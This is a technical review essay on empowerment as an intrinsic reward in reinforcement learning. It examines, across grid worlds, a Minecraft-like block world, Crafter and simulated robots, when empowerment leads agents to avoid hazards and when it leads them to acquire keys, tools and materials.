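A key differs from a doorway because the agent has to fetch it before it can use the extra space. Mohamed and Rezende mapped empowerment in two rooms with a door between them and a key that opens it. Empowerment is highest around the key until the agent picks it up, and then it is highest near the door. The peaks appear without any task reward, in the order a person would use the key and the door.

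The first peak alone does not show that the agent will pick up the key, because being able to choose whether to take it already increases the number of outcomes. Suppose the agent stands on a key in open ground, far from any door, with a horizon of five steps. It can reach 61 cells without the key, or spend one step picking it up and reach 41 cells with it, for a total of 102 outcomes, or 6.67 bits. If it cannot put the key down again, picking it up reduces the outcomes to 61, or 5.93 bits. A greedy agent would then stay on the key without taking it, even if the key opened a large room ten steps away. A closer door or a longer horizon could reverse the comparison by bringing the room within reach. Predicting whether the agent will take the key therefore requires comparing the values just before and just after the pickup, as well as mapping where they peak.

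*The Geometry of Empowerment* reports how an agent behaves when it can pick up a key. The world is a 5 by 5 grid with a hallway through the middle. The agent starts at the bottom of the hallway, in cell (4, 2), and the key is at the top, in cell (0, 2). The agent can enter the side areas only while it holds the key. It can move, stay still, and pick up or put down the key, but it can do the last two only in the key's original cell. Ji and her co-authors again used empowerment as the only reward and trained the policy with 200,000 iterations of Q-learning. They set γ to 0.99, so the average future time was 99 steps ahead.

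The trained policy walks up the hallway, picks up the key and returns to the centre of the room, cell (2, 2). The shortest route to the key passes through this cell, so the agent leaves the centre to fetch the key and then comes back. An agent that simply preferred the middle of the room would have stopped there on the way up. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that empowerment alone can make an agent acquire a key.

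The key is easy to acquire in this world. Taking it requires only a few steps, and the agent can return it, so no option is permanently lost. The dynamics are deterministic, and Ji and her co-authors knew them when they computed the rewards. They did not test a key that opens nothing, which would show how much of the attraction comes from the side areas and how much from being able to hold or leave the key itself. Still, the agent returns to the centre after picking up the key, so it is not simply staying where it can pick the key up and put it down.

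No one else in these worlds owns or needs the key, so an agent that acquires it deprives no one. Testing whether an agent would take a key that a rival needed would require a world with a rival.

*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested agents that also had a task, using three environments from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 square of cells, mostly in front of it, and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. In MultiRoom, it has to pass through unlocked doors to a goal in the third room. In DoorKey, it needs a key to open the door to the goal. In KeyCorridor, it has to open one door to find a key, unlock another door with it, and pick up a ball.

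Massari and colleagues compared a standard learner with two others that earned an additional intrinsic reward. The curious agent's intrinsic reward was high when its network compressed an observation poorly. The "empowerment-inspired" agent had two networks that predicted the next observation, but only one received the agent's last action as input. Its intrinsic reward was the difference between the two networks' losses, which is large when the action affects what happens next. This reward depends on the actions the agent actually takes, so it is closer to effective than to potential empowerment, and it covers only one step.

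Each agent had ten training runs per task. The table gives the average number of time steps before an agent first succeeded consistently, with runs that never did counted as 10 million.

| Task | Standard learner | Curious agent | Empowerment-inspired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| DoorKey | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| KeyCorridor | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

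The empowerment-inspired agent's clearest advantage over the standard learner was in MultiRoom, which has no key, but the curious agent was faster still. In DoorKey, no differences were statistically significant. When Massari and colleagues left out one run in which both the standard learner and the empowerment-inspired agent had failed, the curious agent was faster than both, and those two still did not differ from each other.

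In KeyCorridor, the empowerment-inspired agent was the fastest. It was clearly faster than the curious agent, but its advantage over the standard learner was only just significant (p = 0.041). Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose the tests' direction after looking at the training curves. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The two key tasks therefore provide little evidence that empowerment makes agents especially good at finding keys.

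These tasks are also weak evidence of whether an agent takes a key because it gives control. Every agent has to take the key to solve DoorKey or KeyCorridor, even the standard learner with no intrinsic reward. The measure was how soon an agent solved the task. A better test of acquisition would include a key that isn't needed for the task and count how often each agent picks it up.

### Bricks, pickers and brooms

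Mohamed and Rezende also gave their agent bricks. In one experiment, lava flows from a source at the bottom of a maze and eventually fills it. Contact with the lava resets the agent, which can protect itself only by building a wall at the entrance to one of the corridors. A greedy planner with nine possible actions built the wall and stopped the lava. In a second world, a single corridor with flowing lava, the agent also protected itself with bricks. Neither experiment had a task reward.

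A brick takes up a cell, like a fixed box, so laying one would normally lower empowerment. Here it also prevents the lava from covering many more cells. The planner considered only one action at a time, so laying each brick had to look better than the alternatives at the time, not just as part of a complete wall. The agent used the bricks to keep space it already had, so this is an example of using a tool for caution. It is weaker evidence of acquisition because the agent did not have to gather the bricks first. Mohamed and Rezende show successful paths but do not compare the planner with other agents or say how often it failed.

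In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi studied a tool that the agent has to fetch before using. Their world is a 10-by-10 grid with a can, a waste bin and the tool, a picker. The agent loses a point for every step until the can is in the bin. It can push the can with its body, but changing direction then takes several steps. If it walks up to the picker, the picker attaches to it for the rest of the episode. The can sticks to the picker, and the agent can swing both round in a single step. The fastest solution takes 15 steps, including the detour to fetch the picker.

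Rasheed and colleagues computed maps for two sets of outcome variables. The first set is the full state, which consists of the positions of the agent, the tool and the can. With a horizon of one step, the cells around the tool score between 2.6 and 3 bits. An agent in open space without the tool has the usual five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. With the tool attached, it can have eight outcomes, or 3 bits, because it can also move the tool. The increase comes from control over the tool's position and does not depend on the can, so the tool attracts the agent in the same way as a movable box.

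The second set of outcome variables contains only the can's position, and Rasheed and colleagues call the result "object empowerment". With a horizon of one step, it is 1 bit next to the can and zero everywhere else, so the agent has no reason to fetch the picker. With six steps, it is 4.3 bits next to the picker (about 20 possible positions for the can) and 3.6 bits next to the can (about 12). The picker has value at this longer horizon because the agent has enough time to fetch it, reach the can and move the can.

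To see whether these values affected learning, Rasheed and colleagues trained one agent with the task reward alone and two with a small additional reward for empowerment. Over ten runs, the standard agent needed an average of 37,438 episodes to learn the task. The agent with five-step empowerment over the full state needed 31,003, and the one with six-step object empowerment needed 28,841. Both empowerment agents needed substantially fewer episodes than the standard agent, but the difference between them is smaller than the standard deviation of either.

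Early in training, both empowerment agents spent more time with the picker attached than the standard agent did, so they were finding it earlier in the episode. The agent with full-state empowerment picked it up earliest but did not learn the task fastest. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that it may have had trouble finishing because its empowerment is low when the can is in the bin. The experiment shows that an empowerment reward can make agents acquire a tool sooner, but not that they would have fetched a useless tool, because the task reward also favoured the picker.

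A second experiment compared the picker with a broom, which can push the can but does not stick to it. The agent had one of the two tools attached from the start, so there was nothing to acquire. With a horizon of three steps, object empowerment averaged over all states was 0.52 bits with the picker, 0.28 with the broom and 0.23 with no tool. With the task reward alone, agents needed 15,555 episodes to learn with the picker and 52,872 with the broom. Adding a reward for object empowerment reduced these figures to 11,672 and 37,658.

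Empowerment over the full state ranks the tools differently. With a one-step horizon, the picker and the broom have identical values, and the values around the broom do not change when the can is far away. With longer horizons, the broom can even have the higher value, because the agent can leave the can behind and so create more combinations of positions. An agent that maximized this quantity might therefore choose the worse tool for the task, or pick up a tool simply because it can move it around. Neither tool in these experiments required any preparation, whereas in the survival game Crafter the agent must gather materials before it can build tools.

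## Do caution and acquisition appear in the same agent?

Most of the worlds described so far could reveal only one of the two behaviours. The pendulum gives the agent nothing to collect, and the grid with the key has no hazards. Mohamed and Rezende's planner came closest to showing both when it walled off lava with bricks, but it did not have to gather the bricks first. Two studies combine hazards with materials that the agent has to gather. Salge and colleagues put a planner into a three-dimensional block world in 2014, and Ji and colleagues trained an agent in a survival game in 2026. In both, an agent without an assigned task avoided danger and collected things. The planner follows a single rule, so both behaviours must come from that rule. Ji and colleagues' agent consists of two policies with different rewards, which makes its results harder to interpret.

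### A world made of blocks

Salge and colleagues used a three-dimensional grid world inspired by the computer game Minecraft. Each cell is empty or contains the agent, a block of earth or, in some experiments, lava. The agent can carry one block at a time and takes one of twelve actions each turn. Four actions move it north, east, south or west, and if a block is in the way, the agent climbs onto it if the cell above is free. Six more, one for each neighbouring cell including those above and below, take a block from that cell or place the carried block there. The other two are to destroy the carried block and to do nothing. The agent falls if there is nothing under it, but earth blocks stay in place without support.

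The agent has an exact model of this world and greedily chooses the next state with the highest score, breaking ties at random. It scores each state by sparse sampling, counting the different places that 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions reach from there. This is a tiny fraction of the roughly 15 million billion possible sequences, but the sample only has to cover the places the agent can reach, which are far fewer.

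Only the agent's position counts as an outcome here, so the agent gains from taking a block only if it can then get to more places or find them more easily. In Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 grid, by contrast, a movable box raised empowerment because the box's position was one of the outcomes.

Whether the agent collects blocks depends on its body. Salge and colleagues compared three bodies in a world of 3 by 3 by 8 cells, with earth in the lowest five levels, and let each agent act for 1,000 turns. The climbing agent usually dug into the ground and built staircases from the blocks, which took it to the upper levels. In a typical run, its empowerment rose until about turn 700, after which the agent mostly stayed at the top of its staircase. An agent that could fly also took blocks, but only to destroy them, which cleared a shaft down the middle of the world. It often left the corners standing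 because clearing them would have gained it too little to justify leaving the middle. A third agent, which could walk but not climb, usually left the ground as it was.

The third agent avoided going into a hole that it could never have got out of. However, its score includes underground places that it could dig down to but not return from, so an irreversible option raises the score as long as the agent does not use it. Salge and colleagues mention a variant by Kim and Polani, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only the states from which the agent could return.

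### Bridges, islands and tunnels

In the next experiment, a stream of lava divides an area of 5 by 6 cells into two unequal parts, and a climbing agent starts on the smaller part. The agent dies if any of the six cells next to it contains lava, and its empowerment is then zero because its commands no longer move it. Lava flows into empty cells below it, and sideways where the ground beneath it is solid, so an agent that digs in the wrong place can release the lava.

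The agent usually took a block from a cell at a safe distance, placed it over the middle of the stream and crossed to the larger side. Nearly all agents did this immediately. Salge and colleagues say that the agent never touched the lava and usually didn't remove the earth that held the lava back. They don't say how many runs this experiment had or how many agents failed to build a bridge.

Building a bridge takes several moves in the right order. The controller compares only the states one move ahead, but the agent still builds the bridge because each step raises the count by itself. Before the agent has a block, a random sequence reaches the far side only if it includes taking a block, placing it over the lava and crossing. Once the agent is carrying a block, the sequence needs only the last two steps, so more of the 1,000 samples should end on the far side. Salge and colleagues point out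 that the agent has no goal of crossing, though an observer might think it had planned to cross from the beginning.

In the last experiment, the lava spreads. The world is 8 cells long, 3 wide and 7 high, with earth in the lowest four levels. The agent starts in one corner, and a block of lava lies above the ground in another. The lava spreads every five turns, so it spreads three times in each of the agent's 15-step simulations.

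At first the lava made little difference. The agent moved to the middle and dug or placed a few blocks, and all its actions led to similar counts, between 55 and 65 places. From about turn 10 the counts fell, because the lava cut short more and more of the simulated sequences. Most often, the agent then put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. Sometimes this island was a single cell, and the agent did nothing more. The next most common response was to dig a hole, close it overhead with a block and dig a network of tunnels. In other runs, the agent had already placed some blocks, mostly incidentally, and then placed or removed a few more to stop the lava with a dam and a trench. The trench works because lava that flows into a one-block hole spreads no further.

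Salge and colleagues observed about 50 runs of this experiment, and no agent died. With so few runs, the true death rate could still be as high as about 6%, but the result is much better documented than the bridge. The runs all started from the same state and differed only in the random sampling, yet some agents ended up on one cell and others with a set of tunnels. The counts help explain why survival was more reliable than acquisition. Near the lava, a fatal action has a far lower count than a safe one, so sampling errors cannot change the choice. Taking another block usually changes the count only slightly, so sampling errors can determine whether the agent takes it.

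The tunnels also show that the agent does more than avoid lava. In the run that Salge and colleagues plot, the agent dropped into its hole at about turn 40, when the count was very low for every action. It then dug until it could reach more places than an agent on an island. On several turns it could have taken a block from its ceiling, which would have let the lava in, but the estimated count for that action was near zero.

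Salge and colleagues consider it "safe to assume" that an agent with a large penalty for touching lava would also avoid it, but would not dig a cave for the sake of mobility or build bridges. That is plausible, but the study has no comparison agent to test it. The planner also had an exact model, so the study shows that one objective can favour both behaviours, but not that an agent could learn them.

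### From skills to a score

Ji and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn such behaviour in a much larger world, Craftax-Classic. It has the same tasks as Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that Danijar Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), but runs about 250 times faster. The player explores a newly generated map, gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies and skeletons. It must also eat, drink and sleep, because running out of food, water or energy reduces its health. The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron sword. Some depend on others, with up to eight levels of dependency according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and collecting a diamond is at the deepest level.

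Sampling random action sequences would find little here, because making a tool takes many specific actions. SEE, short for Skills Estimate Empowerment, instead measures how many different things the agent has learned to do from a state. It trains two policies together. A seeking policy looks for states with high empowerment, and a skill policy acts on a code, written z. Training repeats the following steps:

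1. The seeking policy acts for the first 100 steps of an episode. The state in which it stops is the switch state, s₀.
2. The program draws a code at random, and the skill policy acts on it for the rest of the episode, up to 900 steps.
3. The program also makes copies of the switch state and runs skills with new codes from them. A classifier learns from these extra runs to recover the code from the switch state and a later state, on average about 20 steps on.
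4. The skill policy earns reward when the classifier can recognise its code, as in ordinary skill discovery.
5. To score a state, the program draws eight codes and averages the long-run reward that the skill policy can expect from that state. This average is the estimate of empowerment.
6. The seeking policy receives the estimate as its reward.

Suppose the player has an empty inventory and nothing useful is near. Every skill will leave the inventory empty for a while, so the classifier can do no better than chance and the score is close to zero. If the player has wood and stands beside a crafting table, one skill can make a pickaxe, another can make a sword, and a third can keep the wood. If these three skills are equally likely and the classifier always identifies them correctly, the score is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The seeking policy can therefore raise the score by gathering wood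 before the skill begins.

In theory, the estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment, provided the program learns the values correctly. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of steady improvement requires a perfect classifier, which no neural network is. Switching policies within an episode matters in practice because it trains the skill policy in the places that the seeking policy reaches. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the seeking policy earned few achievements in Crafter.

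The reward for skills also changes during training. The classifier gives each code a score f, which is high when the change from s₀ to the new state s′ matches the code:

f(z) = z · [φ(s′) − φ(s₀)] / 0.1

Here φ is a learned summary of the outcome variables. The skill policy's reward is

r = f(z) − λ log (average of exp f over random codes)

With λ = 0, the policy is rewarded for making large changes in the direction of its code. The reward also subtracts the score that other codes would receive for the same outcome when λ = 1. The sum estimates empowerment only when λ = 1, but the subtraction also discourages exploration. Ji and colleagues therefore keep λ at 0 for the first 30% of training, raise it steadily to 1 over the next 50%, and keep it at 1 for the rest.

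### What the agent did in Crafter

The agent sees its surroundings as 1,345 numbers and chooses among 17 actions. Only 12 of those numbers are outcome variables, and they describe the agent's inventory of the game's six materials and six tools. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because full control over them would include skills that lower the player's health on purpose. This is sensible, but it means the score rewards control over possessions directly and survival only indirectly.

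The same choice affects the achievement count. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists 22 achievements, and 16 of them change the inventory. Six of these are for collecting materials, six are for making tools and four are for placing objects, which uses up materials. The other six achievements are drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant, waking up after sleep, defeating a zombie and defeating a skeleton. An agent could therefore have a high count but be poor at survival.

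Ji and colleagues report that SEE consistently unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode without being rewarded for them. They trained it five times with different random seeds and tested each trained agent in 128 new worlds. The estimate of empowerment rose steadily during training. According to them, the best earlier method without task rewards reached about 5.5 achievements "with the same training".

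That earlier method comes from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026). It rewards the agent for reaching states from which the future is hard to predict. Unlike empowerment, this reward does not depend on whether the agent controls that future. The agent outperformed several other exploration methods in Craftax-Classic. It also reached most of SEE's total, so an agent can acquire a good deal in this game without seeking control.

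The comparison is also less even than it looks. Mohamed and colleagues list 1 billion training steps, as does the main text on SEE, but Ji and colleagues' settings for their Crafter curves give 2 billion steps per seed. The longer figure fits the schedule for λ, which reaches 1 at 1.6 billion steps. The scores may come from halfway through such a run, but λ would then have been only 0.4. Neither figure for SEE includes the extra runs from copied states, which add 0.9 simulated steps for each counted one and bring the total to 1.9 billion or 3.8 billion. SEE also had the benefit of a designer's decision about which outcomes matter, because it was restricted to the inventory. Mohamed and colleagues describe no such restriction in this game.

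The achievement count does not follow the empowerment estimate closely either. When Ji and colleagues fixed λ at 0, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, although its reward no longer estimated empowerment. With λ fixed at 1, it learned far fewer. In another variant, where the classifier did not use the copied states, the achievement count was high while the estimated empowerment collapsed. So the push to make large changes accounts for part of the result.

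Ji and colleagues illustrate the individual behaviours with examples, and these vary in how much they can support:

| Reported behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 7 to 8 achievements per episode | Average over five seeds, 128 worlds each |
| Gathering materials and making tools | Example episodes, one seed each |
| Building a "house" of plants and crafting tables | One seed, with selected episodes of building from the other four |
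| Dodging and killing zombies and skeletons | Example from one seed |

Gathering and tool-making are very likely common, because an agent can hardly reach seven achievements without them. We know that the agent also built a house and fought enemies, but not how often. Ji and colleagues don't report how long the agent lived or how often enemies killed it.

The achievement count covers the whole episode, but the seeking policy controls only the first 100 steps. In one episode that Ji and colleagues describe, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. The skills that followed from there included sleeping, making a pickaxe, planting, collecting stone, building a furnace and defeating an enemy. Ji and colleagues say that the seeking policy accrues empowerment and the skills spend it. In this episode, acquisition began under the empowerment-maximizing policy,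 while the fight happened under a policy rewarded for producing recognisable inventories.

The house is also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues say the agent builds it at night, when enemies appear, and interpret it as a defence. But they also list house-building among the skills. Placing a crafting table or a plant removes materials from the inventory, so a skill could earn reward by placing many of them, whether or not they kept enemies out. The agent also learned to build the house "early in training". If that was in the first 30% of training, when λ was 0, the reward was not yet an estimate of empowerment. Comparing how much the agent builds with and without enemies would help show whether the house is a shelter.

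### An agent rewarded only for staying alive

Ji and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive and 0 when the episode ended. They report that it learned only survival skills and not the more complex crafting. This comparison takes up one sentence of the paper, but it is the most useful one for the question of caution and acquisition. It is close to the comparison Salge and colleagues had imagined for lava.

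The result suggests that an agent can learn to be cautious in Crafter without acquiring much. It also makes it less likely that SEE makes tools mainly because they help it survive. If that were the main reason, the agent with the survival reward should have learned to make them too. But Ji and colleagues don't report this agent's achievement counts, survival times, number of seeds or training length. Their wording also doesn't rule out that it did some simple crafting. The observation is qualitative, and others would have to repeat the experiment and report figures.

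It is easy to see why the two rewards would overlap. An episode in Crafter ends when the player dies, and so does the flow of reward. If we ignore discounting, the total empowerment that an agent collects is

total = number of steps survived × average empowerment per step

An agent that receives a reward of 1 per step gains from living longer, as the empowerment agent does, but only the empowerment agent also gains from having wood or a table. Almost any reward that is positive at every step gives an agent a reason to stay alive. An agent that earned a point for each step spent near water would also have a reason to avoid zombies. Survival in Crafter is therefore weak evidence that an agent avoids death because death has zero empowerment. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a one-legged robot was a cleaner test in this respect, because episodes continued after a fall.

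Discounting limits how far ahead this caution extends. SEE's discount factor in Crafter is 0.95, so for the skill policy, a reward 100 steps away is worth 0.6% of an immediate one. Being killed now by a zombie in the next cell would therefore remove nearly all of the policy's discounted reward, while dying of hunger much later would remove almost none. This fits the survival skills that Ji and colleagues describe, which mostly concern enemies.

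The comparison also lacks an agent that crafts without regard for survival, though it includes one that survives without complex crafting. We cannot tell whether the empowerment agent lives longer than the agent with the survival reward. Materials and tools might protect the empowerment agent, or collecting them might expose it to more enemies.

### Empowerment in human play

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Crafter, measured empowerment but did not reward any agent for it. The researchers recorded 24 adults and 26 children who played for up to 20 minutes without being told the aim of the game. They also trained three kinds of agent for 1 million steps, with 13 runs each, and added one that acted at random. One trained agent was rewarded for novelty, another for visiting varied states, and the third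 for achievements and regaining health, with a penalty for losing health.

Lidayan and colleagues then calculated each player's empowerment from the recorded moves. They described a state by what the player was facing, its inventory and any recent rise in its food, water or other status levels. For every state, they estimated from the player's own experience how well a single action determined the next state. They treated actions the player had never tried in a state as having random results. Finally, they added up the empowerment of all states. The total measures how much control the player has discovered during the game, rather than the control available in its current state.

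Among both adults and children, players with higher empowerment tended to unlock more achievements. So did players with higher entropy, which here measures how varied the visited states are. Information gain, which measures how much new experience each episode brings, did not consistently show this pattern. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment increased steadily throughout play. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that an agent might do best by seeking variety first and control later.

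We cannot infer from the correlation what the players were trying to do. Part of it probably comes from how the total is calculated, because a player who makes new tools also reaches new inventory states, each of which can add to the sum. A high total can also be a by-product of pursuing something else. No agent was rewarded for empowerment, yet the agent rewarded for achievements and health had about as much of it as the novelty agent, and both had more than the children.

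For agents, it is uncertain whether success even correlates with entropy and empowerment. Two earlier abstracts of the study, both titled *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, differ. One calls it surprising that agents with intrinsic rewards did not show the same relationship as humans. The other reports the correlation in both humans and agents. Lidayan and colleagues caution that their sample is small and that the measures are sensitive to how one describes a state.

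The study also has little bearing on caution. When a player dies in Crafter, the next episode begins in a new world with an empty inventory. But the total adds up experience from all episodes, so dying does not lower it. A reckless player who dies often but tries many things each time could score higher than a careful one who stays alive and discovers little.

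## Does one quantity explain both behaviours, and when do they separate?

Empowerment can produce both caution and acquisition. In a deterministic world, it measures how many outcomes an agent can reach, which a trap reduces and a useful key increases. But neither behaviour follows from the definition alone. In a corridor small enough to work out by hand, changing the horizon or what counts as an outcome can remove one behaviour and leave the other. Learning agents also act on an estimate of their empowerment, which may be wrong.

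### A corridor with a trap and a key

The corridor has a trap at its left end, followed by cells 1 to 4, a locked door and cells 5 to 7. The agent can move left, move right or stay where it is, but it can never leave the trap once it enters. It picks up the key by entering cell 3. Only the agent's position counts as an outcome, so the key is valuable only because it opens the door. On each turn, the agent scores every state one step away and moves to the best one, or stays put if no move would improve its score.

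Suppose the horizon is three steps. In the trap, the agent has one possible outcome, or 0 bits. From cell 2 without the key, it can end up in the trap or in any of cells 1 to 5, because by walking right it picks up the key and passes the door on the third step. That makes 6 outcomes, or 2.58 bits. From cell 3 with the key, it can also reach cell 6, which makes 7 outcomes, or 2.81 bits. An agent that starts in cell 1 therefore moves away from the trap to cell 2 and then takes the key. Cell 4 also gives 7 outcomes, so the agent stays in cell 3 and never opens the door.

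The same comparison of counts produces both moves, but only at some horizons:

| Horizon | Trap | Cell 1 | Cell 2, no key | Cell 3, with key | What the agent does in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Leaves the key |
| 2 steps | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Leaves the key |
| 3 steps | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Takes the key |
| 4 steps | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Takes the key |
| 5 steps | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | Leaves the key |

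The agent avoids the trap at every horizon, since even at one step the trap scores 1 and cell 1 scores 3. It takes the key only at a horizon of three or four steps. With a shorter horizon, the calculation covers too few steps past the door for the key to matter. With a horizon of five steps, the count from cell 2 includes every place in the corridor, because the agent could still fetch the key later within those steps. Fetching it now gains nothing, so the scores tie and the agent stays in cell 2.

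The result at five steps depends on a sharp cut-off. The grid agent in *The Geometry of Empowerment* fetched its key even though the future time in its calculation averaged 99 steps ahead. That time is random and sometimes soon, so being one step closer to something can still raise the score.

A short horizon can also miss effects that depend on a combination of actions. Belikov (2026) gives an example in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial and research agenda. The agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. Nothing visible happens after the first choice, and after the second the world shows whether the two choices differed. If the agent has no memory of its first choice, each choice alone carries no information about what it sees next, so an agent that adds up one-step scores gets zero, even though the two choices together carry one bit. A combination lock has the same structure,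 so an agent that scored single steps would have no reason to approach one.

### An entrance with no exit

We now replace the trap with a one-way entrance to a closed room 7 cells wide and 4 deep. The entrance is the middle cell of one long side. Inside, the agent can move in four directions, but it can never return to the corridor.

From the entrance, an agent with a horizon of three steps can reach 16 cells (7 in the nearest row, then 5, 3 and 1), so its empowerment is 4 bits. From cell 1 it can reach 13 cells, 4 in the corridor and 9 in the room. It can reach 9 from cell 2, and only 7 from cell 3 with the key. An agent in cell 2 therefore walks away from the key to the entrance, enters the room and stays there. It gives up all seven cells of the corridor, including three it has never visited.

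With a longer horizon of five steps, the decision reverses and the agent stops outside the room. The entrance scores 26 and cell 1 scores 28, because from cell 1 the agent can still reach 6 cells of the corridor as well as 22 of the room. So the drive penalises losing options within the horizon, not irreversibility itself. The room is as irreversible as the original trap, which left the agent with only one outcome, but for a while it offers more outcomes than the corridor does.

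Kim and Polani's "sustainable empowerment", which counts only the states from which the agent could return, helps only from some starting positions. Applied to positions in this corridor, it lowers the score of cell 1 to 4 and that of cell 2 to 5, because an agent that enters the room can't get back out. Cell 3 with the key scores 6, so an agent in cell 2 now takes the key. But the room's entrance keeps its score of 16, because the agent can return to it from anywhere in the room, so an agent that started in cell 1 would still walk in.

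*The Geometry of Empowerment* describes a milder case, in which a hill is easier to descend than to climb. The agent rewarded for empowerment climbs to the top, where every route down is open. One could call this caution, because the agent avoids a descent that is hard to undo, or acquisition, because it takes the best position, and the calculation does not distinguish between the two.

### What counts as an outcome

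In the original corridor, the outcome was the agent's position. Suppose it also includes whether the agent holds the key. With a horizon of three steps, the agent can then reach 8 outcomes from cell 2: the trap, cells 1 and 2 without the key, and cells 1 to 5 with it. Once it takes the key, which it cannot put down, it can reach only 7. The agent therefore stays beside the key without taking it, as in the earlier open-ground example, but it still avoids the trap.

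Ji and colleagues tested how the choice of outcome variables affects learning agents. They used SEE, the algorithm that trains one policy to find good starting points for another policy's skills. A simulated four-legged "ant" shares a walled arena with a ball that it can kick. In the Ant version, all 42 state features count as outcomes, including the ant's joint angles, its position and the ball's position. In AntSoccer, only the ball's two coordinates count. The seeking policy acts for 100 steps, then a randomly drawn skill takes over for 300. They trained five agents per version for 500 million steps each and tested them in 128 new episodes.

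In Ant, the seeking policy walks to the middle of the arena and stays there, and the skills spread out from there in all directions. In AntSoccer, the seeking policy goes to the ball, and the skills kick or dribble it in different directions. The algorithm and the body are the same in both, so the designer's choice of outcomes decides whether the ant goes to open space or to an object.

The two destinations are closer together than this description suggests. In AntSoccer, the ball starts at the centre of the arena, and the ant starts 80% of the way from its Ant starting area to the centre. In Ant, the ball lies 1.5 metres past the centre. An ant that went to the middle would therefore do fairly well on both of the distances that Ji and colleagues measured. The skills are better evidence of the difference, because only the AntSoccer skills involve moving the ball. Placing the ball near a wall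 would have been a stricter test of the seeking policy.

The robot gripper experiment comes close to that test. Three blocks lie in the corner of a bounded play area, and the gripper starts far away, at the middle of an edge. Only the blocks' positions count. The seeking policy moves the gripper behind the blocks and keeps it there, and the skills then knock the blocks in different directions. A preference for central positions cannot explain this, since the gripper ends up in a corner. The gripper holds a useful position without moving anything, just as the agent with the key did at the centre of its room. It does not collect the blocks, and no reward depends on building with them.

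None of these tasks contains anything that could damage the ant or the gripper. The ant's preference for the middle, if it counts as caution, is caution about walls that restrict its movement. Under AntSoccer's outcome variables, an injury to the ant would matter only if it stopped the ant from moving the ball.

Whether the resulting position is useful for anything else also depends on which outcomes matter later. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a guarantee for worlds with a finite number of states. Someone draws a random reward for every state, with no state favoured over another, and the agent picks the best of its skills for that reward. On average, the reward it obtains is at least

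information between skill and later state, in nats ÷ (0.8 × √(2π))

The divisor is about 2, and a nat is 1.44 bits. More information therefore guarantees more reward, on average, when the coming task is unknown. The guarantee fails if the later rewards depend on only some features, because a state can then carry any amount of information and still barely help. For example, an ant may have excellent control of its own joints but be in a poor position to do anything with the ball.

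### When the estimate is wrong

Ji and colleagues ran Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 variational method and Zhao and colleagues' 2020 method on the same tasks. In Ant, the ant barely moved under either method. It had failed to find the better position, though this could look like caution because a stationary ant never gets stuck against a wall. In AntSoccer, the ant sometimes reached the ball under Zhao and colleagues' method, but then kicked it into the corner of the arena, where the ball has the least room to roll. An agent with accurate empowerment scores would have a reason to avoid this, just as a Sokoban player has a reason not to push a box into a corner. With the gripper, agents trained with either method disturbed the blocks but did not stay near them.

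Ji and colleagues, who proposed the new method, ran these comparisons themselves. Neither older method had complete public code, so they wrote their own versions, with fixed action sequences of 30 steps for Mohamed and Rezende's method and 100 for the other. They trained only three agents with Mohamed and Rezende's method. On a pendulum and a ball in a box, their versions gave the same ranking that Zhao and colleagues had reported, which makes a gross programming error less likely but does not show that the settings suited an ant with many joints.

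An estimate can also be high for a useless reason, such as the twitching that Ji and colleagues warn about. Belikov considers a world in which the next state is simply the agent's action plus some noise, and shows that the information grows without limit as the noise shrinks. If both are normally distributed, the information in bits is

½ log₂(1 + (spread of the movement ÷ spread of the noise)²)

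With noise of a tenth of a millimetre, a joint that twitches by about a centimetre carries 6.6 bits. Two joints that twitch independently carry 13.3 bits, as much as a walk of about a metre forwards or backwards. With noise of 5 centimetres, each twitch carries only 0.03 bits and the walk carries 4.3. Ji and colleagues therefore add noise to the states on which they train the classifier in these tasks, so that skills have to differ by more than the noise to earn a reward.

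*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that for any number of skills and any distance, however small, there is a continuous world in which all the skills are distinguishable even though their results lie within that distance of each other. If rewards change smoothly from place to place, all these skills earn nearly the same reward. High empowerment in such a world therefore gives the agent no useful choice and predicts neither caution nor acquisition.

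Ji and colleagues compared two ways of training the classifier. The stricter version, which they also used in Crafter, relies only on runs from copied states and matches the definition of empowerment. The looser version uses pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path, which gives more varied data. In Ant, with 42 outcome features, the stricter version learned to recognise skills by small perturbations despite the added noise, and its score was high even though the seeking policy hardly moved. The main results for the ant and the gripper come from the looser version. When the outcomes included only the ball or the blocks, agents trained with the stricter version also learned to approach them.

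A more flexible classifier also made the results worse. The standard classifier summarises each state separately and compares the two summaries, while the flexible one takes both states as input together. In Ant, the flexible classifier produced higher estimates of empowerment but worse behaviour. In AntSoccer, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 with the standard classifier, and the finished skills barely moved the ball. Ji and colleagues trained only three agents for each variant, so the exact numbers could change.

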